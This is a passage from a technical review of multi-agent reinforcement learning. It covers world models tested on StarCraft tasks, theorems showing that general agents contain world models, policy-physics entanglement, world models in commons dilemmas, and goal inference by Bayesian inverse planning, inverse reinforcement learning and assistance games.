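Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in AI and sees only the area around that unit. The joint predictor is useful here because whether an enemy survives depends on how many agents attack it.

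The table compares MA-JEPA with another world model, DMAWM, which builds on the second version of Dreamer, and with the model-free methods MAPPO, QMIX and MAT. It shows the average percentage of battles won, with the standard deviation across training runs in brackets. Each average comes from at most three runs.

| Task | Training steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
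| 2s vs 1sc | 100,000 | 97.3 (2.5) | 95.7 (5.9) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| 2s3z | 100,000 | 78.7 (14.5) | 88.0 (7.0) | 31.3 (24.5) |
| 8m | 100,000 | 92.0 (1.0) | 92.0 (4.6) | 83.0 (10.1) |
| MMM | 100,000 | 91.0 (3.0) | 90.0 (4.6) | 20.7 (17.0) |
| so many baneling | 100,000 | 95.0 (6.1) | 99.5 (0.7) | 77.0 (7.2) |
| 3s vs 4z | 100,000 | 74.0 (7.5) | 95.7 (2.3) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| 2c vs 64zg | 200,000 | 78.3 (9.5) | 75.3 (8.9) | 0.0 (0.0) |
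| corridor | 400,000 | 66.0 (3.5) | 50.0 (44.9) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The two world models perform about equally well. MA-JEPA wins more often on four tasks and ties on one, but DMAWM has a slightly higher average over all eight (85.8% against 84.0%). The only gap that clearly exceeds the variation between runs is on 3s vs 4z, where DMAWM is well ahead. To win that battle, units have to repeatedly approach, hit and retreat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this pattern is too long for MA-JEPA, which predicts only five steps ahead.

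Both world models beat the model-free methods on seven of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. These results measure how much a team learns from little data, and model-free methods might catch up with more data. The experiments also don't show how much the joint predictor contributes, because Kaplowitz and colleagues switched off some of the training signals that reach the local models but kept the joint predictor in every version.

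### Two other designs

In MATWM, a system by Deihim and colleagues, each agent predicts the future from its own information, without a joint predictor. The world model treats other agents like any other unpredictable part of the environment, such as the enemies in an Atari game. MATWM also has a component that predicts teammates' actions. Because old records become outdated, the world model trains mostly on recent experience.

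MATWM won an average of 61% of battles across 12 StarCraft tasks, compared with 57% for the best earlier world model, MARIE, and 24% for the best model-free method. Most tasks allowed only 50,000 training steps. On the 2c vs 64zg task, with 200,000 steps, MATWM won 7% of battles and MARIE won 14%. In 2026, MA-JEPA and DMAWM both won more than 75% with the same task and number of steps, though in separate experiments.

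MATWM's performance sometimes dropped during training before recovering. Deihim and colleagues suggest that the world model temporarily fell behind the agents' changing policies. If so, training on recent records only partly solves the problem. On another set of cooperative games, they estimate from earlier studies that model-free methods would need about a million steps to match what MATWM achieved in 50,000. Its main advantage there may therefore be that it learns in fewer steps.

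Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, kept a central model but made the joint action easier to handle. Their system, DIMA, borrows from diffusion models, the type of AI that generates an image by gradually removing noise. To predict the next state, DIMA starts with pure noise and removes some of it in each step, using one agent's action at a time. Each step therefore involves only one agent's options, not every combination of the agents' actions.

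The next state should not depend on the order in which DIMA considers the agents, so Zhang and colleagues trained it on the agents' actions in random order. Its predictions then stayed consistent across different orders for at least ten time steps. They tested it on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, and on pairs of robotic hands opening a door or a bottle. It beat two earlier world models and three model-free methods. Its average score was similar to that of a version that took in all the actions at once, but its scores varied less between runs.

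In the tests of DIMA and MA-JEPA, all agents on a team share the same reward. The results therefore show that world models can help agents coordinate when their interests already agree, but they provide little evidence about social dilemmas.

### Do general agents need a world model?

The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that agents that pursue a wide enough range of goals cannot rely only on reacting directly to the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently this way because the world is its own best model.

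They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that its transition probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and never randomises. Its goal can be a sequence of sub-goals ("reach this state, then that one") or a choice between several sequences. As before, n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and the agent's success rate must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

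The bound on the error in each transition probability P is proportional to 1/√[(n − 1)(1 − δ)], so even a fairly unreliable agent can contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate needs goals about ten times as long to give the same guarantee as a perfect one. Rare events also require very long goals. To guarantee an error below 0.001 when P is 0.01, even a perfect agent would have to handle a goal made up of nearly 20,000 sub-goals.

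*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, describes the procedure for recovering P. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.35, which the tester doesn't know. The tester offers the agent a choice between two goals, both of which require taking action a in state s 20 times. The first goal succeeds if at most k of those attempts lead to s′, and the second if more than k do. The agent's first action has to show which goal it is pursuing, so the tester doesn't need to wait for the result.

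The tester repeats the question for different values of k. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a probability of 58%, but when k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 60%. A perfect agent switches between 6 and 7, which puts the estimate of P between 0.30 and 0.35. An agent with δ = 0.2 might switch slightly early or late, because the two goals are almost equally good near that point. More attempts give a more precise estimate.

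Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The method may therefore work for agents that are good at most goals but not all, at least in small environments.

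Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and see this as a reason to build explicit models. But their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent has a separate component for making predictions or that it uses predictions to plan. The theorem can apply to an agent trained by model-free methods as well as to Dreamer.

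Cifuentes extended the result to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two goals and still achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. For an agent that can handle 2n + 1 sub-goals, the error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P)L / n ] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[ 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ].

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even when every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts. It only needs to know at the start which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the bound might not hold if speed mattered, and that an agent whose goals concerned only what it could observe might not need to know the underlying world at all.

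Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that do not randomise. The tester can ask whether an agent would rather aim for r successes in a row or m failures in a row. The error then shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

### Co-players as part of the environment

Both papers consider an agent on its own, so applying their theorems to a shared environment is an inference. The simplest case is when the co-players' policies are fixed. In Barfuss and colleagues' two-state example, the environment has a 0.1 chance of collapsing in any round in which one of the two agents defects. If the co-player defects half the time, an agent that always cooperates faces a 0.05 chance of collapse per round. This probability never changes, so the co-player can be treated as part of the environment when applying the theorem. The recovered model would not show how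 much of the risk came from the environment and how much from the co-player.

A co-player with a fixed policy may still react to the past, as a tit-for-tat player does. The theorem covers tit-for-tat if the state includes the agent's last move. If the co-player remembers things the agent cannot see, the state is partly hidden and Cifuentes's version is the relevant one.

A co-player that learns violates the assumption of fixed probabilities. If it gradually stops defecting, the risk falls from 0.05 to 0, so there is no single value of P to recover. Including the co-player's current policy in the state may not make the theorem apply, because the theorem requires a finite number of states that are all reachable from one another. The number of possible policies may be infinite, and a co-player that has learned something may never return to its old policy.

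The fishery violates this last assumption even with fixed co-players, because its fish never return after a collapse. The procedure relies on goals that require repeating the same action in the same state many times, and no fisher can cause a permanent collapse twice. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable fisher must have learned the risk of collapse, which is the prediction that matters most for preserving the fish.

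## Can one model cover both the environment and the other agents?

A single world model can predict both a shared environment and the agents in it, but it may not separate the effects of the environment from those of the agents. An agent that cannot see its partner's actions learns only P(s′ | s, a₁), the environment's rule T averaged over the partner's policy. Many combinations of rule and policy produce the same P, so more data of the same kind improves the estimate of P but does not help separate the rule from the policy.

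### Rotting apples and hungry partners

Suppose an agent finds that 30% of the apples on a distant tree disappear in each round. They may all be rotting, or a partner may be eating them. Or perhaps 10% rot and the partner eats 22% of the rest. These explanations fit the agent's records equally well, but they predict different losses if the partner changes its behaviour:

| Explanation | Partner as before | Partner leaves | Partner eats twice as much |
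|---|---|---|---|
| All rot | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Some rot, partner eats some | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Partner eats them all | 30% | 0% | 60% |

They also call for different responses. If the apples are rotting, the agent should pick them quickly. If the partner is eating them, both might do better by agreeing to leave some to grow.

An agent that sees its partner's actions can separate the effects of rot and eating. It can use the rounds in which the partner ate nothing to learn how fast apples rot, and the full record to learn how often the partner eats. But this works only if the partner's behaviour varies. If the partner ate in every round, the agent would never see what happens to apples left alone.

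The mixture P gives accurate predictions as long as the partner keeps the same policy, so an agent with one unchanging partner may need nothing more.

### Policy-physics entanglement

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) call this problem "policy-physics entanglement". They study two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker. They argue that a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions ends up modeling how the game works against that opponent rather than the game itself. In Battleship, such a learner might expect enemy ships in certain places because past opponents put them there. Its predictions would then be useless against a new opponent who used a different layout.

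Their solution is centralised training with decentralised execution, using a world model that receives both players' actions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this model could be a table of only nine transitions, one for each combination of the players' three options. The result of each combination never changes, so after seeing each one once, the players could do the rest of their training in imagination. Without the opponent's moves, the model could not learn a fixed value for rock from any number of games, because that value depends on how often the opponent plays paper.

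Holeček and Lisý tested this on a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors that doubles the reward whenever somebody plays paper. They trained two world models of the same design, one on both players' actions and the other on only one player's. Both learned to predict the observations, the legal moves and the end of the game. The model trained on both players' actions also learned to predict the rewards perfectly, but the one trained on a single player's actions finished with an average reward error of about 1.0, which was worse than before training. An error of that size is roughly what one would expect from a model with no information about the opponent's move. If both players followed the equilibrium strategy, every option would have an average reward of 0, and a model that always predicted 0 would be off by 0.96 on average.

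They conclude that centralised training is mathematically necessary for learning a sound world model in such games. But solving the identification problem only requires access to the other agents' actions, which an agent can observe for itself in some environments. Their argument is also strongest for rivals, who may deliberately behave in ways that the model predicts badly. A partner with shared interests has no reason to do this, although its policy may still change as it learns.

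Having access to both players' actions doesn't solve every modelling problem either. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's moves, NashDreamer matched the final result of its model-free counterpart with about a quarter of the real experience. But in Leduc poker, a small version of poker, NashDreamer with its default settings did worse than its counterpart because its world model didn't distinguish between different deals.

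### The effect of who plays

Even a model that receives every player's actions learns only about situations the players get into. Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, showed this in a two-player version of Harvest, a game where apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. They trained seven world models on data from different combinations of three policies, one random and two strategic. The strategic policies came from a method that repeatedly trains a new best response to the policies it already has.

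The model trained on data from the strategic policies was best at predicting what players would see. But these policies were highly competitive and tended to strip the orchard, so the data contained few examples of successful picking, and the model correctly anticipated only 26% of the rewards. Adding data from the random policy raised this to 37%, though the margins of error overlap. A group that has always overharvested may therefore have little evidence about what would happen if it harvested less.

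Smith and Wellman also used a second model, called an empirical game, which lists the estimated payoff of each combination of policies. They tried to replace it by playing out games inside the world model, but small prediction errors accumulated and made the payoffs quite inaccurate. The world model could not do both jobs in this case. The empirical game does not predict what a co-player intends to do next, however. Smith and Wellman did not need such predictions during training because they had direct access to the co-players' policies.

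### Two agents and one apple patch

Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo ran an early, direct test of whether world models help selfish agents share a resource. They based their environment on the simulated commons in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). That paper also raised the possibility that trial-and-error learning could promote sustainable use. By contrast, *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) concludes from previous work that groups of reinforcement learners cannot avoid depleting a commons without an extra mechanism, such as punishment or reputation.

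Ríos and colleagues built an environment in which two agents move around a grid with a single patch of apples. Each agent gets a reward for every apple it eats. The chance that an apple grows back is proportional to the number of uneaten apples within a certain distance, so no more grow once the agents eat the last one. The agents can also fire a laser beam that temporarily removes the other agent. Each agent sees only the area around itself, as a raw image. The patch is easier to destroy than in earlier studies because apples grow back more slowly and there are fewer of them per agent.

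The researchers trained some pairs of agents with DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, and others with two model-free algorithms, PPO and R2D2. Each agent learned independently and pursued only its own reward. All the algorithms trained for 2,000 episodes, with standard settings. The measure of success, called efficiency, was the average reward per agent:

Efficiency = (R₁ + R₂) / 2.

The DreamerV2 agents scored higher than both model-free groups. When a single apple remained, they waited for more to grow and never emptied the patch, while the model-free agents kept exhausting it. Ríos and colleagues conclude that understanding both the environment and the other agent's intentions was "crucial" to this coordinated behaviour.

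An agent's best choice can depend on both how the environment changes and what a partner is likely to do. Suppose one apple is left and, while it remains, a new one grows with probability p in each later round. An agent can eat the last apple now for a reward of 1, or leave it and eat only the new ones. If the agent is alone and each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, leaving the apple is worth about 99p, so waiting is better if p is above about 1%. If a partner has a 10% chance of eating the last apple in each round but leaves the new ones, waiting is worth only about 8p, and p has to be above about 12%.

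### What the apple experiment leaves open

The evidence that the agents' models captured intentions comes mainly from pictures. Ríos and colleagues gave the world model an initial scene and had it generate the scenes that followed. When the first scene had more apples, so did the last. The other agent often appeared as a blur across several squares, which suggests that the model's predictions of its movement were uncertain. In some scenes, the other agent was in the middle of the patch eating apples. But the researchers did not measure how often these predictions were correct.

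They also plotted the model's latent states with t-SNE, which arranges complex data on a flat map so that similar items tend to be close together. Scenes in which the agents interacted formed a group, and the agent expected little future reward from them. The latent states therefore contain information about the other agent, but not necessarily about its intentions, since the other agent's position and the number of apples might be enough to produce the same groups.

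Ríos and colleagues did not test the agents with social prediction removed and environmental prediction kept, or the reverse, so the agents may have spared the last apple mainly because their models captured how apples grow. Each model also took in only its own agent's actions, so its predictions mixed apple growth with the habits of one particular partner. The researchers did not test whether the agents would still preserve the patch with a different partner.

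The comparison with PPO and R2D2 is also limited because, as in the StarCraft tests, the world model's advantage may come from learning faster. These model-free agents might have learned restraint with more experience.

It is also unclear how cooperative the DreamerV2 agents were. Their world model predicted attacks on the other agent, and the researchers explain that removing a competitor let an agent eat without risking attack. In the calculation above, driving the partner away reduces the chance that the partner eats the last apple, so aggression can make restraint more rewarding. Efficiency would not reveal this, because it is the same whether each agent eats 50 apples or one eats 100 and the other none. The 2017 study also measured equality, sustainability and peace, which would have helped distinguish shared restraint from one agent guarding the patch.

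The patch is also small compared with the usual test, Commons Harvest, which has seven agents and six patches in the version described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). With more agents, each one gets a smaller share of what it saves by holding back, and driving all the others away is harder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a world model can help selfish agents avoid destroying a resource, but weak evidence that modelling intentions was the reason.

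### Changing what agents want

Another approach is to change the agents' rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave model-free agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, using a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and the sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The α term lowers the agent's utility when others earn more than it does, much like envy, and the β term lowers it when others earn less, much like guilt. Because agents may collect apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals of recent rewards in which older rewards count for less.

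Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has eaten 10 apples and the others have eaten 6 each. Envy then lowers the utility of each of the four from 6 to 1, while guilt lowers the utility of the fifth only from 10 to 9.8. The four therefore have a strong incentive to act against the fifth, which they can do in these researchers' games with a beam that imposes a fine.

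In Harvest with five agents, envy greatly improved the group's results, even when only one agent had it. Guilt helped only a little. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Guilt helped the group cooperate in this game, but envy did not. Ordinary model-free agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an early warning system. Overharvesting causes damage later, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never connect the damage to its cause. Inequality and fines appear almost immediately, so an agent can learn restraint without predicting the collapse. But each agent has to see the others' rewards, and somebody has to build the aversion into its own reward.

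Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for influencing what others do. Agent k's influence is the sum, over every other agent j, of

KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

The first distribution gives j's likely actions after what k actually did. The second averages over all the actions k could have taken. Suppose k moves half the time and stays still the other half, and j heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. On average, j goes with probability 0.5, so k earns an influence reward of about 0.37 for moving. If j ignored k, the reward would be 0.

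In one game of Cleanup, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going to an apple. Other agents could then tell from its movements that there was an apple beyond their view. The reward also significantly increased groups' total rewards in both Cleanup and Harvest.

Jaques and colleagues also trained ordinary agents that could see everyone's actions but received no reward for influence. Seeing the actions helped, but less than the influence reward did. The comparison is useful because it adds information about other agents without changing the reward, although seeing what others are doing is not the same as predicting it.

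The two approaches can also work together. In one version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to calculate its own influence reward, so it didn't need access to the other agents' internal workings. But influence doesn't always benefit the agent being influenced, and the researchers note that the reward might not lead to cooperation in every environment.

These experiments show that groups can preserve a commons without a world model. They don't show which approach works better, because the apple-patch study used two agents in a harsher environment and did not compare DreamerV2 with agents that had altered rewards.

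### A world model with a teammate predictor

Several recent designs give the agent a separate component for predicting other agents. In MATWM, the world model by Deihim and colleagues, a transformer reads an agent's own history of latent states and estimates the probability of each action that each teammate could take. Training compares these estimates with what the teammates really did and penalises the predictor by

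L_team = −Σ log p̂(aⱼ),

where p̂(aⱼ) is the probability it gave to teammate j's actual action. These errors do not affect how the agent encodes its observations, because teammates' actions can be noisy, especially early in training.

The agent uses the estimates to choose and evaluate its actions but not to predict the next state, so MATWM's model of the environment still contains the teammates' habits.

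Deihim and colleagues tested what happens without the teammate predictor. The first three rows show the percentage of StarCraft battles won and the others show average reward:

| Task | With predictor | Without predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83.0 | 65.0 |
| 8m | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| so many baneling | 74.0 | 0.0 |
| Cooperative Pong | 54.5 | 56.3 |
| Pistonball | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 146.8 | 130.0 |
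| Pure Coordination | 6.8 | 5.9 |

They conclude that the predictor matters most when many agents need to coordinate closely. They suggest that in Cooperative Pong, an agent mostly needs to follow the ball, and predictions about its partner may distract it.

QMIX, a model-free method without a teammate predictor, won 60% of battles on 8m with the same amount of experience, so the task doesn't require an explicit model of teammates. The two zeros may have occurred because removing the predictor disrupted the rest of MATWM, whose policies and critics normally rely on its output.

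Externality Mushrooms is the closest of these tasks to a social dilemma. Some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them, while others benefit the whole group or everyone except the eater. Without the predictor, the average reward fell by about 11%, but this is less than the variation between runs of the full system. The effects were clearest in battles where all the agents were on the same side.

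### Separating the partner inside the model

*Dreaming Of Others* proposes a cleaner separation. It divides Dreamer's latent state into two parts:

zₜ = [zₜ(env), zₜ(team)].

The model's environment part reconstructs what the agent sees, and its teammate part predicts the partner's next action. The model then uses both agents' actions to predict what happens next, as the transition function T does in a Markov game. If the partner changes, the agent could in principle update the teammate part and keep what it has learned about the environment.

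An extra loss compares the predicted actions with the partner's real ones and encourages the teammate part to change predictably over time. The agent can then sample different kinds of partner in imagination and practise with each. It needs to observe nothing about the partner except its actions.

However, the design does not guarantee a clean split. The agent usually sees the partner, so the environment part must contain at least the partner's position to reconstruct the scene. It could also encode some of the partner's habits. The paper reports no experiments, but it suggests testing the design on simple particle simulations, on Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, and on Melting Pot, a collection of social environments.

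### MetaMind

Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026), in *MetaMind*, use an agent's knowledge of itself to model its teammates. The agent has a goal, represented by a list of numbers, and a belief, which summarises its situation in light of that goal. It learns and acts as follows:

1. It learns a world model that predicts its next belief and reward from its current belief, goal and action.
2. It learns to work backwards from its own actions to the goal and belief behind them. It already knows the right answers, so nobody has to label the data.
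3. It checks each inferred goal and belief by testing whether they would lead it to take the same action again.
4. It applies the same backward reasoning to a teammate's visible actions, then predicts what the teammate will do next.
5. It combines its inferences about all its teammates and compares imagined plans before choosing an action.

The researchers tested MetaMind on 13 StarCraft tasks. It won an average of 83% of battles, compared with 81% for MARIE, an earlier world model that uses centralised training. MetaMind did better than MARIE on nine tasks and worse on four. A decentralised world model in which agents exchange messages won 57%. Modelling teammates separately therefore gave MetaMind only a small advantage over MARIE when the team stayed the same, although MetaMind achieved this without centralised training.

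MetaMind's advantage over MARIE was much larger when a teammate changed. On eight tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced one agent in each fully trained team with an agent from another training run. The rules of the battle stayed the same, so this is close to a direct test of the entanglement problem. MetaMind teams won 62.7% of battles on average, compared with 25.9% for MARIE teams.

This would be expected if MetaMind keeps its knowledge of the environment separate from its expectations about teammates. But the two systems differ in many other ways, including how they plan, and MetaMind has a procedure for adjusting to a new teammate from a short record of that teammate's actions. The experiments compare complete systems and do not test MetaMind without its goal inference. Performance generally improved as the number of steps the agents imagined ahead increased from 5 to 15, with less benefit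 at 20.

It is also unclear how much the agents had to learn about one another's goals. The researchers list goals for twelve maps, and nine of those have only one category of goal. On those nine, an agent may still need to infer what a teammate believes or is about to do, but it gains nothing from inferring the teammate's category of goal.

Wang and colleagues proved that the method correctly identifies a teammate's goal under certain conditions. Roughly, the difference between how the two agents would act on the same goal must be less than half the difference that changing the goal would make. They acknowledge that the method assumes a shared task structure and may fail when agents are adversaries or only weakly cooperative. In a fishery, for example, an agent trying to preserve the stock might see another fisher take a small catch and infer the same intention, when the other fisher is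 waiting for the fish to grow before taking them all.

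## How does an agent infer what another agent wants or intends?

A fisher's small catch may reflect restraint, a plan to take more later, or a mistaken belief that few fish are left. An observer could try to predict the fisher's next catch, infer the fisher's goal, or work out what the fisher believes about the lake.

Predicting an agent's next action, inferring its goal and inferring its beliefs are separate tasks. A fisher's past catches may be enough to predict the next one, but the goal gives a better idea of what the fisher will do if conditions change, and the belief matters when the fisher is mistaken. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a machine with a theory of mind should be able to explain why people act as they do. Systems that only extrapolate a person's path, for example, cannot do this.

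### Bayesian inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions will achieve it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running this process backwards, from actions to goals. They used Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing anything. P(actions | goal) is how likely the agent would be to act this way if it had that goal. To calculate it, the observer has to assume something about how well the agent plans. Baker and colleagues assumed that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes make mistakes, so that the probability of an action is proportional to

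exp(βQ),

where Q is the action's value for achieving the goal. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If β is 0, the agent acts at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action.

Suppose a walker is heading for either a café or a library, and the observer thinks both are equally likely. A step to the left is worth 2 more than a step to the right if the walker wants the café, and 2 less if the walker wants the library. With β = 1, someone going to the café steps left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone going to the library does so with probability 0.12. If the walker steps left, the probability of the café becomes

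(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

The result is quite different if the observer assumes a less reliable walker:

| Probability of the café | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| After one step left | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| After two steps left | 0.98 | 0.73 |

An observer who assumes β = 0.25 needs to see eight steps to the left to become as confident as an observer who assumes β = 1 is after two. The same walk is therefore stronger evidence for an observer who thinks the walker is more rational.

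The observer can also predict the next action by averaging over the possible goals. After one step to the left, the probability of another step to the left is 0.79 with β = 1, but only 0.53 with β = 0.25.

Baker and colleagues compared this kind of inference with human judgments. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

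The researchers tested three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that looked only at the alien's latest move. The table shows how closely each one's answers correlated with people's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Assumption about the alien | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
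| It may visit a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| It is heading where it last moved | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best version of inverse planning because the latest move usually indicates the goal. The two differed most when the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to goal B. If the alien walked around the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when its latest moves fitted both equally well. Under the simple rule, A and B were about equally likely.

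The version with one fixed goal fitted people's ratings best when β was low, because it could explain a detour only as a mistake. The version with changeable goals could explain the same detour as a change of mind, and in the first experiment it fitted best with a higher β. An observer's estimate of how rational an agent is therefore depends on which goals the observer considers possible.

Baker and colleagues' models predict actions and infer goals but not beliefs, because they assume the alien knows the whole maze. If an alien wanted B but had not noticed the gap, the models would wrongly count its detour as evidence against B. The researchers sketched a more general model in which an agent's beliefs depend on what it can see, but did not build it in this paper. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering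 another agent.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In the maze, the observer chooses from a short list of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses an agent's behaviour to try to recover its reward function, which gives a value to every action in every state. A machine with a person's reward function could do more than copy the person, because it could find better ways to get what the person wants or pursue the same aims in a new environment.

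Some early algorithms searched for the reward function that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume, as Baker and colleagues did, that people are noisily rational.

Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless; doubling every reward, for example, does not change which action is best. An observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching the agent in more environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, described a problem that more observation cannot solve.

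Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only the policy. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

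Suppose a fisher takes 10 tons a month. These explanations all fit:

- The fisher wants nothing in particular and takes 10 tons out of habit.
- The fisher values taking 10 tons for its own sake and does what is immediately rewarding.
- The fisher hates taking 10 tons and always does what is immediately worst.
- The fisher wants a steady income for years and plans fairly well.
- The fisher wants to ruin the lake and plans extremely badly.

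An observer can predict the fisher's catch without knowing whether the fisher wants a steady income or wants to ruin the lake. But an observer who wants to help needs to know, because advice that serves one goal would frustrate the other. Without further assumptions, a helper cannot rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three explanations are almost as short as a description of the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. A realistic account of someone's preferences and biases would probably be longer. Reversing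 both the reward function and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first proof because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann had to assume a "reasonable" language that they could not define exactly.

Given their result, an observer can still infer preferences, but only by making assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that β is positive. In the walking example, an observer who assumed β = −1, meaning that the walker tends to choose the worse option, would put the probability of the café at only 0.12 after seeing one step to the left. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observers often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of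 these assumptions.

Many human errors are systematic, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, but noisy rationality treats mistakes as random. An observer who assumes a positive β can therefore still infer the wrong goal. If the walker wants the library but takes two steps towards the café out of habit, an observer who assumes β = 1 will be 98% sure that the walker wants the café.

### Assistance games

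In inverse reinforcement learning, the observed person usually acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person and the observer work together, so the person benefits from being understood. Researchers also call assistance games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the name Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave them in 2016.

An assistance game is a Markov game with two players, a human and an assistant. Both receive the same reward,

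R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R and the goal θ. Only the human knows θ. The assistant has to infer it from what the human does.

The shared reward gives the human a reason to act in ways that reveal their goal. Suppose someone is building one of two houses with identical walls but different floors. Working alone, they could start with either part. If an assistant is watching, they may do better to start with the floor, so that the assistant can tell which house to build. The assistant has a reason to wait or find out more when it is unsure, and to do the parts the human is not already doing.

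Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant must plan while uncertain about the goal, even if the human's policy is fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, even when the players' interests are identical. It proposes a learning method for communication games, one type of assistance game. Most earlier experiments used small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer.

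### A test in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger problem. In a version of Minecraft, a human builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for each mistake.

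AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the system that learned to play chess and go at a superhuman level. It works as follows:

1. A neural network reads the history of both players' actions.
2. It estimates which type of block belongs at each location in the finished house, and what the human will do next.
3. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
4. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate different sequences of actions and choose one.
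5. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the results of the search, and its predictions closer to the real plan and the human's real actions.

The network therefore predicts actions and infers a goal, but it does not model the human's beliefs.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistant with a simulated human. Working alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house on average and used 200 building actions. With AssistanceZero, the pair completed 80% and the simulated human needed only 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best assistant trained with PPO, a model-free method. PPO assistants tended to learn to build little or nothing because most of their guesses early in training were wrong.

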